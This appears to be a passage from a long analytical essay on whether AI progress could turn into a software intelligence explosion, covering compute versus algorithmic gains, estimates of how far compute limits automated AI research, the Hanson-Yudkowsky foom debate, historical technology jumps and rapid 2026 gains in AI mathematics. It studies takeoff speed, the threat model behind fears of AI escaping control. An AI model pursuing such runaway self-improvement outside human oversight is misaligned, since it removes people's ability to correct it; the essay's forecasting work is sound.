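Capability also grew quickly while training compute hardly grew. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 but did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that scores on an index of many benchmarks rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before.

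The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers teach them to do this largely through reinforcement learning during post-training, which follows pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training had typically used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, so developers had plenty of room to expand it. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that on some science and maths benchmarks, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times as much pre-training compute.

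This is hard to reconcile with the idea that capability depends only on the size of the final training run. But developers were using more compute in other ways. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and the new methods needed many experiments. Developers could also increase post-training compute about tenfold every four months, but only while it remained a small part of the total. Epoch AI therefore expected growth in total training compute to pick up again.

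PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164 on the same capability index. Two points is about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. It's hard to say how much the larger run helped without knowing how much compute went into Fable 5.1.

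Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which studies of training compute leave out. METR (2026) notes that scores on many tests rise roughly with the logarithm of spending. If scores keep rising as spending increases, a score measured at one fixed cost can be misleading. Suppose an old model and a new one both score 40% at $1 per task, but each tenfold increase in spending adds 5 points for the old model and 10 for the new one. At $1,000 per task, they score 55% and 70%. The new model is better only with the extra computation, just as the Transformer's advantage depends on the amount of training compute.

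Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models for this reason. When they included them, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and others, finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Excluding the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it has fallen about threefold a year. That rate happens to match Ho's old figure, but it concerns the cost of running models. Byrnes thinks the decline comes mostly from distilling ever better large models into small ones.

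### What "driven by compute" can mean

The best models seem to have improved mainly because developers trained them with more compute, at least from 2022 to early 2025 and before reasoning models. Much of the measured software progress probably would not have happened without growing training runs. If growth in training compute slowed, software progress as people usually measure it would probably slow too.

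This does not mean that compute alone would have been enough. In the two-line example, an LSTM needed 7.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, most of the compute that went into GPT-6 Astra, to match a Transformer trained with 10²³ FLOP. The evidence also cannot support a single percentage for compute's share, because the answer depends on the models in the sample, the baseline and whether the question is about the best model or the cheapest adequate one.

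A software intelligence explosion depends on how fast software can improve when compute is roughly fixed, and no historical estimate measures that directly. Ho thinks existing estimates of r are biased downward by assuming that software improves only threefold a year, and upward by crediting researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. On balance, he considers an explosion less likely than he used to, but still possible.

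Past progress may also be a poor guide to progress at larger scales. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so improvements that depend on scale become easier to notice as training runs grow. Runs of 10²⁷ FLOP could reveal many methods that nobody would have noticed at 10²² FLOP. If so, automated researchers could have more to discover on today's chips than we would expect from the history of small models.

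## Whether limited computing power would hold back automated AI research

Automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas as well as to run. At the end of 2025 OpenAI's hardware could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, and roughly half of its computing went to research. Two thousand human researchers sharing that half would get 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each per year, enough for one experiment about 1/190 the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run. The 20 million automated researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate would get 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, about a two-millionth of that run.

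People who expect computing power to be a bottleneck say that nobody can tell what works in machine learning without trying it. A million automated researchers might then achieve little more than a thousand, because both groups would soon be waiting for the same limited supply of chips. Progress could even slow down afterwards, because ideas get harder to find and each further gain would take more experiments than the last.

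### How easily labour can replace compute

Economists describe this kind of problem with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how readily a producer swaps one input for another when their relative price changes. A taxi company needs one driver for each car on the road whatever drivers cost, so its σ is 0. If researchers' wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a laboratory with a σ of 2 would use four times as much compute per researcher, while one with a σ of 0.5 would use only 1.4 times as much. Inputs are *substitutes* if σ is above 1 and *complements* if it is below 1.

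The usual formula for combining compute K and research labour L, if both matter equally at the start, is

research input = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows how many times faster research would go if labour increased while compute stayed fixed. These figures don't account for ideas getting harder to find.

| σ | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
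|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | no limit |

If σ is 0.5, multiplying labour by a million achieves almost no more than multiplying it by a thousand, whereas if σ is 2, it achieves nearly a thousand times as much.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to measure σ for AI research. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation they estimated headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research and for training. Some wages came from financial statements, but many came from job advertisements and salary websites.

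Their baseline model asks how much more research compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages:

ln(research compute / employees) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

The answer was a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

Their other model replaces compute with the number of *near-frontier experiments* a company can run, meaning experiments whose size keeps up with its largest models. This number is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant that reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. With this change, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for taxis and drivers.

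The same history can support either answer to whether limited compute would hold back automated AI research. Suppose that over ten years compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company's staff grows tenfold, and its research compute and training compute each grow 1,000-fold.

- *Counting compute.* Research compute per employee has grown 100-fold after a tenfold change in relative price. Since 10² = 100, σ is 2.
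- *Counting experiments.* A near-frontier experiment takes 1,000 times as much compute as before, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The company can still run the same number of them, but with ten times the staff, experiments per employee have fallen tenfold. Since 100^0.5 = 10, σ is 0.5.

The value of σ matters a great deal for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion only requires r, the returns to research effort, to exceed 1, as in the basic model of the feedback loop. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the research input must exceed 1. With a labour share of one-third and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r, the product is between 0.4 and 0.6. If σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware requires ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed staff of humans could set one off without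 any automation, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because the figures for research compute are mostly assumed. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. In their data, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run therefore never changes, so the estimate of −0.10 depends entirely on how headcounts varied.

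The assumed 1:3 ratio of research compute to training compute could be badly wrong without affecting the results, as long as the true ratio stayed constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, a ratio of 9:1. But the results could change if the ratio changed over time. In the example above, if research compute had grown only 100-fold while training compute grew 1,000-fold, both calculations would give a σ of exactly 1.

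In every variation Whitfill and Wu tried, the frontier-experiments model gave a σ close to 0 or below it. The baseline σ stayed above 1 with data from 2020 onwards (1.49) and with DeepMind alone (2.30), but fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe that result as qualitatively similar, although a σ below 1 makes the inputs complements rather than substitutes. There is some reason to prefer the frontier-experiments model, because if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed σ so much. But that model relies more heavily on the fixed ratio. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

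### Getting more out of the same chips

Tom Davidson makes the most detailed case against a bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was responding to Epoch AI, which cited an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI argued that if AI research were similar, a software explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

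Davidson replies that estimates for other industries usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, so extending them to a millionfold increase in labour is guesswork. The estimates also count workers without allowing for smarter or faster ones. They tend to be higher over longer periods, when firms have time to reorganise, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in days.

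His other argument is that most of these estimates imply a speed limit he can't believe. He thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers on today's chips could surely speed up software progress by more than 10 times, and probably by more than 30, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. He bases this on his judgement and on conversations with AI researchers. A sceptic could accept a low limit instead, but the reasons for expecting a higher one are specific enough to examine.

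A huge research staff could choose its experiments much better. Twenty million automated researchers could argue over their ideas, pick the best thousand and give each one 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute, instead of running 20 million tiny experiments. They could also watch every run and stop it as soon as it looked like failing. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one. The median answer was six times faster. Current models are not yet that good at choosing experiments, as Anthropic's test of Mythos's research suggestions showed. And once a laboratory is choosing its experiments about as well as anyone could, more thought gains it very little.

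Learning what they need from small runs would help researchers even more. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that small models have a worse reputation than they deserve. They are much more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so careless experiments on them give misleading results.

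However, some ideas that work in small runs fail in large ones. Forethought's notes on scale dependence mention a paper in which filtering the training data improves small models, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) cites a proof that the best mixture of factual text and ordinary web pages can shift as models grow. *Small-Scale Experiments* acknowledges that its methods suit model design better than data research, which makes them less useful if data accounts for much of recent progress. Small runs alone also can't show whether their results will hold at larger scale, so some large runs are still necessary.

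In Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model, a company that can extrapolate from runs a thousand times smaller can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. But if that ability stays constant, the bottleneck remains, because the number of experiments is still fixed. To remove it, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

More efficient software should also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. AI has already contributed a little to this. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. Davidson thinks this undermines the whole objection, since the number of experiments would grow along with the number of researchers.

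Chan and colleagues point out, however, that the same efficiency gains also go into frontier models. If useful experiments have to keep pace with those models, a company can run no more experiments than before. It could run more by pausing improvements to its best model and using the freed computing power for research, but this would help only if the findings still applied to the more capable models it built later.

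Davidson also objects that if this version of the argument were right, software progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen, yet software progress didn't slow down. This is a good point against the strictest form of the bottleneck, but it is weaker than it looks because much of the progress in those years came from scale-dependent innovations, which would run out on fixed hardware.

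Some efficiency gains also have low limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that control a chip's arithmetic. If these run at 50% of the maximum speed, research can at most double their speed. Gains are similarly limited when AI can improve only part of a process. If two necessary steps each take half of the compute, and AI eliminated the compute needed for one, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with new model designs. They therefore expect spurts of growth that stall when the remaining steps become the bottleneck.

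Large training runs take months, which would delay research even if there were enough chips for every experiment. Developers can keep improving a finished model instead of training a new one, but experiments on reinforcement learning may also need fairly large models. Forethought gives some evidence that reinforcement learning works poorly on small models, which learn a narrower range of behaviour and stop improving sooner.

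Davidson argues more broadly that only one of these routes has to work. The formula in the table treats research as a chain limited by its weakest link, whereas a laboratory full of AI researchers could concentrate on whichever method needed the least compute. This argument would be more convincing if the routes were independent, but most of them end with a test on a large model, so a shortage of large tests would affect most of them.

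### Scale-dependent innovations on both sides

Small experiments can also hide good ideas. Suppose a new design were only 5% more efficient than the old one at 10²¹ FLOP, but its efficiency relative to the old one doubled with every tenfold increase in compute. (The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew slightly faster than that.) At 10²⁷ FLOP, the new design would be about 67 times as efficient. A researcher limited to runs of 10²¹ FLOP might well mistake the 5% gain for noise, or prefer another idea that gave a constant 20% gain.

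Forethought argues that such innovations can support either side. In its view, each increase in compute makes new improvements possible, and researchers gradually exhaust them. If compute stops growing, researchers have only the remaining improvements to find, which counts against an explosion. Automated researchers with very little compute would also need more skill to recognise a good idea, because its advantage would be harder to see.

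However, the pool of algorithms that work at today's scale may be much larger than the pools at earlier scales, and human researchers have had little time to explore it. If an intelligence explosion began later, after training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, many algorithms might be available that nobody could find or use today.

How the available compute is divided would therefore matter a lot. A company that can do runs of 10²⁷ FLOP has access to the pool at that scale, but OpenAI's annual research budget in the example would cover only ten such runs. Automated researchers could use the pool properly only if much smaller runs, perhaps at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, showed enough of an idea's advantage. Present evidence suggests that smaller runs would sometimes show enough.

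### Who expects a bottleneck

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is one of the best-known sceptics about a software intelligence explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published on 27 November, he said the main disagreement was over whether better AI systems could keep improving AI research with a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data. An explosion would require this feedback to continue over many orders of magnitude and deliver about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a higher figure. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put it above 50%. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that limitations such as the need for huge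 amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly.

Davidson's estimate is closer to Erdil's than to Kokotajlo's. In 2025 he gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. Given his range for σ, he can take bottlenecks seriously and still expect research to speed up dramatically at first. In the table, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds research up 10 times if σ is 0.83 and 32 times if it is 1. The two cases diverge widely only at a millionfold increase, where the speedups are 24 times and 1,000 times.

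Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the whole loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. By their rough calculation, it would be if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived, though it seems to be rising. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) lists shortages of data, experiments and compute among the possible causes of an acceleration fading, but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Whitfill, who co-wrote both the note and the most worrying estimate of σ, therefore does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

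Several leading developers told Albergotti in 2026 that they worried about having spent too little on compute. This shows that more chips would be valuable, but not that more researchers would be useless. If a company spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute and one-third on labour, and divides the money sensibly, doubling its compute should increase its research input by about 59% and doubling its labour by about 26%. Those figures describe small changes around the present mix, and they are compatible with nearly any elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and labour.

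In practice, hardware won't stay fixed either. The chip analyst Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each went from about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity or less to more than 5 during 2026, and that their computing power grew three- to fourfold. If AI labour became so plentiful that only compute limited research, research input would grow as fast as compute, or three- to fourfold a year. OpenAI's total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, so even a severe bottleneck could leave progress roughly as fast as it has been. Progress would be slower if experiments had to get larger as frontier models did.

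### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Ho and Whitfill think statistics on past progress have little more to offer, and would rather run experiments. They propose three:

- *Separate data from algorithms.* Researchers would train models on different combinations of old and new data and methods. If most of the gains came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely.
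- *Randomise compute budgets.* Some researchers would get much more compute than others, and the experimenters would compare how many useful innovations each group found. If a tenth of the compute produced nearly as many, that would favour Davidson. If discoveries fell almost in proportion, it would favour the sceptics.
- *Test small discoveries at large scale.* If methods that win in small runs usually win in big ones, automated researchers can do most of their work cheaply. If the rankings often change, they can't.

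Dwarkesh Patel's study of public datasets was a small version of the first experiment, and it found that data accounted for more of the gains than model design. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he draws a different conclusion from the one Ho and Whitfill suggest. He argues that the datasets improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, and that machine-learning researchers did this work without expertise in other fields. If so, automated researchers could do it too. The case for an explosion would be weaker if progress turned out to depend on data that only people or slow physical experiments can supply.

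Only a few companies could afford the large-scale test, and randomising budgets is also expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing human labour with AI labour in such experiments or, cheaper still, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

Asking managers about the effect of doubling labour probably wouldn't reveal much about σ. With equal weights, doubling labour alone speeds research up by a factor of 1.33 if σ is 0.5, 1.41 if it is 1 and 1.46 if it is 2, and no manager could reliably tell those apart. With a hundred times the labour, the factors are 2, 10 and 30. A company can't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could assign a hundred times as many AI agents to a team, hold the team's experiment budget fixed and see how much more the team discovered.

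Companies may already have some of the necessary data. Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss the case for making it public in Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. They found no public data on spending to run AI systems. Competition makes it hard for companies to grant such requests, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment showed.

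## Whether the move from narrow skill to superintelligence would be gradual or sudden

Takeoff could be gradual even if AI systems sped research up tenfold, because they might find only a long series of small improvements. It could also be sudden at today's pace of research, if one idea made a system with a few strong skills better than people at nearly everything. Which is more likely depends on what general ability consists of.

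### Yudkowsky and Hanson on what intelligence is made of

Yudkowsky began debating this question in 2008 with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" means one AI becoming far smarter than anything else around, over weeks or hours. Both expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, but they disagreed about whether a single system could get far ahead of everyone else.

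Yudkowsky thinks intelligence is mostly a matter of design and that good designs come from deep insights. During the debate he guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, and perhaps only one or two important ones. He didn't expect hardware to be the obstacle. He thought a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind about as smart as a person's if it had the right software, and maybe one from 1996 could too.

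Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but he thinks most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms. Whatever changed made people good at things evolution never selected them for. For example, people can design cars, even though the brain has no part specialized for that as the visual cortex is for sight.

Hanson thinks ability is the sum of many tools, most of them useful only for certain jobs. Even a powerful tool needs thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he gives the example of locomotives. The best locomotive improved in steps, but the biggest steps made up a small fraction of the total gain. If AI is similar, no developer will find enough of the tools and improvements alone, and many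 systems will improve together as developers copy and buy from one another.

Hanson also reads human evolution differently. He thinks several modest changes to the brain made language and culture possible, and people then accumulated knowledge over a very long time. If a group of humans were given a better brain design but left in a forest, cut off from everybody else, Hanson thinks the rest of humanity would still outcompete them.

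His reading is less reassuring now than it was in 2008, because language models start with much of the knowledge that human culture has accumulated. An AI that made a similar leap would not have to wait for inventions such as writing.

By Davidson's conversion, a brain four times as large corresponds to 4 to 16 times as much training compute, and frontier training runs grow by that much in 10 to 21 months. They have grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and no single 4- to 16-fold increase has produced anything like the difference between a chimpanzee and a person. That is some evidence against a sudden leap from scale alone, but much weaker evidence against one from a change in design.

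### AlphaGo Zero and language models

The original AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, used a single network, was trained without human games, and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted this as evidence against Hanson, because DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and the program got better. Computer Go had also gone from far below professional level to far above it in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself.

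Hanson replied that he had always expected simple tools to make quick progress on narrow problems, so one more such tool was very weak evidence. He later agreed that AlphaGo was a "lump", but thought it was in line with earlier lumps in the previous 70 years of computing. Hanson seems mostly right. Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games and learn each result immediately, whereas nobody can practise running a company that way. Hardware mattered too, and Yudkowsky suggested that other groups might be unable to copy the program because they lacked Google's specialised chips. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that AI can quickly pass the human range in one field, but Go could not show whether the same would happen with general ability.

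Language models are better evidence, and they partly support both men. Yudkowsky says that GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even he had argued for, whereas Hanson had expected developers to train systems for many separate domains. A language model is hard to describe as a collection of separately built parts, because one network learns to predict text and can then translate, write programs and answer legal questions.

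However, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the predictions in the debate, could not find a clear statement by Yudkowsky that simple designs would generalise so well. It gives Hanson the better record overall:

- *Computing power.* Progress depended on enormous growth in compute, which Yudkowsky had treated as secondary.
- *Sharing.* Nearly all developers now use similar designs, so an improvement in one system usually helps others.
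- *Small steps.* OpenAI's Sam Altman attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to a hundred little things rather than a few big ones.

The review does not settle how important human knowledge is, though developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written. It supports Yudkowsky's view of Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts that Hanson had considered promising.

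General ability came from a simple design, but it came gradually, as developers added text and chips. In *AI Risk Again*, Hanson (2023) accepts that text predictors might reach human level with enough data and hardware, but denies that this would be enough for foom. The AI would also have to be very good at designing and testing new kinds of AI, and its owner would have to keep rivals from using the crucial innovation in the meantime. AI systems already do part of the research at leading companies, so they are closer to meeting the first condition than they were in 2023. The second still looks difficult, because the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about seven weeks of progress apart in September 2026.

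### Jumps in other technologies

Hanson's case relies on how technologies usually improve, which other researchers have tried to measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it exceeds 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke it.

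Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years' worth of progress, and 15 had a large jump. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events produced all of these jumps. AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower. Even in this sample, large robust jumps contributed only 14% of the total progress in an average trend. The sample included two measures of AI, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither had a jump of even ten years. AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks, did not count as a ten-year jump, though there were only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

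Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that some of the ten jumps came from crossing a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as the fastest ocean liners, but it could not cross an ocean. Planes then improved year by year in both speed and range. In 1919 one flew the 1,600 miles or so across the Atlantic at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the transatlantic speed record jumped suddenly after sixteen years of gradual improvement in planes.

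Nuclear weapons were a sudden jump in the technology itself. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice as powerful as TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight because they used a different source of energy.

In other cases the pace of progress changed. A superconductor discovered in 1987 beat the temperature record by 140 years' worth of progress, and after that the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41.

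These results make a very large jump in AI look unlikely, and AI Impacts has said it finds the arguments for treating general AI as an exception uncompelling, though not decisively so. But the survey's threshold for a jump is too high for its results to rule out a sudden takeoff. The thousandfold gain in efficiency that Byrnes's scenario might bring equals only 4.3 years of growth in training compute. AI Impacts would not count that as a jump, but AI is advancing so quickly that this much progress arriving at once could take it most of the way to full automation.

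### Scores and ability

People who say that AI has jumped, or will, can mean three different things:

- A *score* can jump while the ability behind it rises smoothly, as the transatlantic speed record did.
- AI can become superhuman *in one field* long before it does so in others.
- *General ability* can jump, so that AI suddenly becomes much better at nearly everything.

Only a jump in general ability would directly make takeoff sudden. The most striking recent changes are in scores.

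ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in small interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so almost 30 points depended on the setup.

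The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, shows a much steadier rise. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, it would rise about nine points in the eight months from March to November 2026, which is ordinary progress.

Both results can be true if a task requires many correct steps in a row. An AI that gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of the tasks. At 90% per step it completes 12%, and at 98% it completes 67%, so a steady gain in reliability can produce a sharp rise in the score. Compute also grew over those eight months, since GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest disclosed training run.

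A straight line on the index can't prove that ability rose evenly. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Individual scores are also uncertain. The 90% range for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, runs from 133 to 138, which is about four months of progress at the current rate. A jump equal to a few months of progress could go unnoticed within that range, but one equal to several years should be obvious.

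Reasoning models sped up progress. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, and at that rate a gain that now takes three years would have taken seven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* checked this by fitting different curves to past results and testing how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. This looks more like the superconductors after 1987 than like nuclear weapons, because progress got faster without a visible jump.

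The acceleration also took more computing power. Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* attributed more than two-thirds of the gains from reasoning models to longer thinking, though Wiblin concluded in July that this effect was smaller than people had believed.

Training runs can produce small jumps even when the supply of chips grows smoothly, because developers train a model of record size only every year or two and improve it in between. Mythos, rumoured to have five times as many parameters as its predecessor, made such a jump on Anthropic's own index. Wiblin expects another whenever a developer trains a model of record size.

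Ordinary office work shows even less sign of sudden change. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to rate 41 language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The success rate was only 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. If it had collapsed beyond a certain length, each small improvement would have raised that limit and suddenly made a whole group of longer tasks possible.

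The study used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model would save at least 10% of the time, so its sample excludes work that AI could not help with. The data also end shortly before AI agents became much more useful in late 2025. Newer models in the study improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, but the comparison can't show how much of that improvement came from larger training runs.

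### Superhuman ability in mathematics

AI has come closest to a sudden takeoff in mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school problems still challenged AI in mid-2024. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls this the tipping point. By the end of that year, AI was solving problems meant for top experts. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart.

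Famous problems were then solved in quick succession. *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists disproofs of a 30-year-old conjecture and a 153-year-old conjecture in late July, and ten results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra on 1 August. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

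*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. If those six months counted as a single step, they would be a jump of more than 33 years by AI Impacts' method.

The capability index shows no such jump over the same period, probably because of another threshold. All of these problems had defeated mathematicians for years, so an AI that improves steadily will solve none of them for a long time, then a great many within a few months. Anyone who followed the field could see the earlier stages, as Christiano's argument that cruder versions come first would predict. But AI went from struggling with school problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis in under two and a half years, and nearly all of the effect on research mathematics came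 in the last six months. This also supports Yudkowsky's point that smooth progress can have sudden effects.

Finding the answers took surprisingly little computing power. The text the model generated to solve OpenAI's ten problems would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's usual prices, or $200 per problem. That excludes whatever OpenAI spent on problems the model failed to solve, as well as the cost of training the model, which took a record amount of compute. Still, once a model is good enough, it can transform a field within months on existing chips.

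Mathematics suits AI unusually well because developers can check many answers automatically and reward a model for getting them right. Wiblin reports that the amount of such feedback seems to be the best predictor of where AI improves fastest. But a general-purpose model settled the unit-distance question without using mathematical software. It worked methodically through possible approaches until one succeeded, using ideas already in the literature. This model fits Yudkowsky's view of intelligence better than AlphaGo Zero did, because it could also write essays and computer programs.

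### Where ability is still uneven

Models have not become much better at nearly everything, as they should have if general ability had jumped along with mathematics. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy and that some model had previously got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text, so using more computing power to answer a question is not a general remedy.

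Models are also poor judges of research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of ideas for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test is too small to show that models have got worse. Guessing would get 46 pairs right on average, and any score from 37 to 55 would be unremarkable, so even the best model's 55 was barely better than chance. But a jump in judgement like the one in mathematics would be obvious even in a test this small.

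Running a business is harder still. In one simulation that Wiblin describes, models turned $500 into about $10,000 by managing a vending machine, whereas a year earlier they had reached $1,000. The designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. An AI manager of a real café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin points out that nobody has a good way to tell whether AI is improving faster at messy work like this or at neatly defined tasks.

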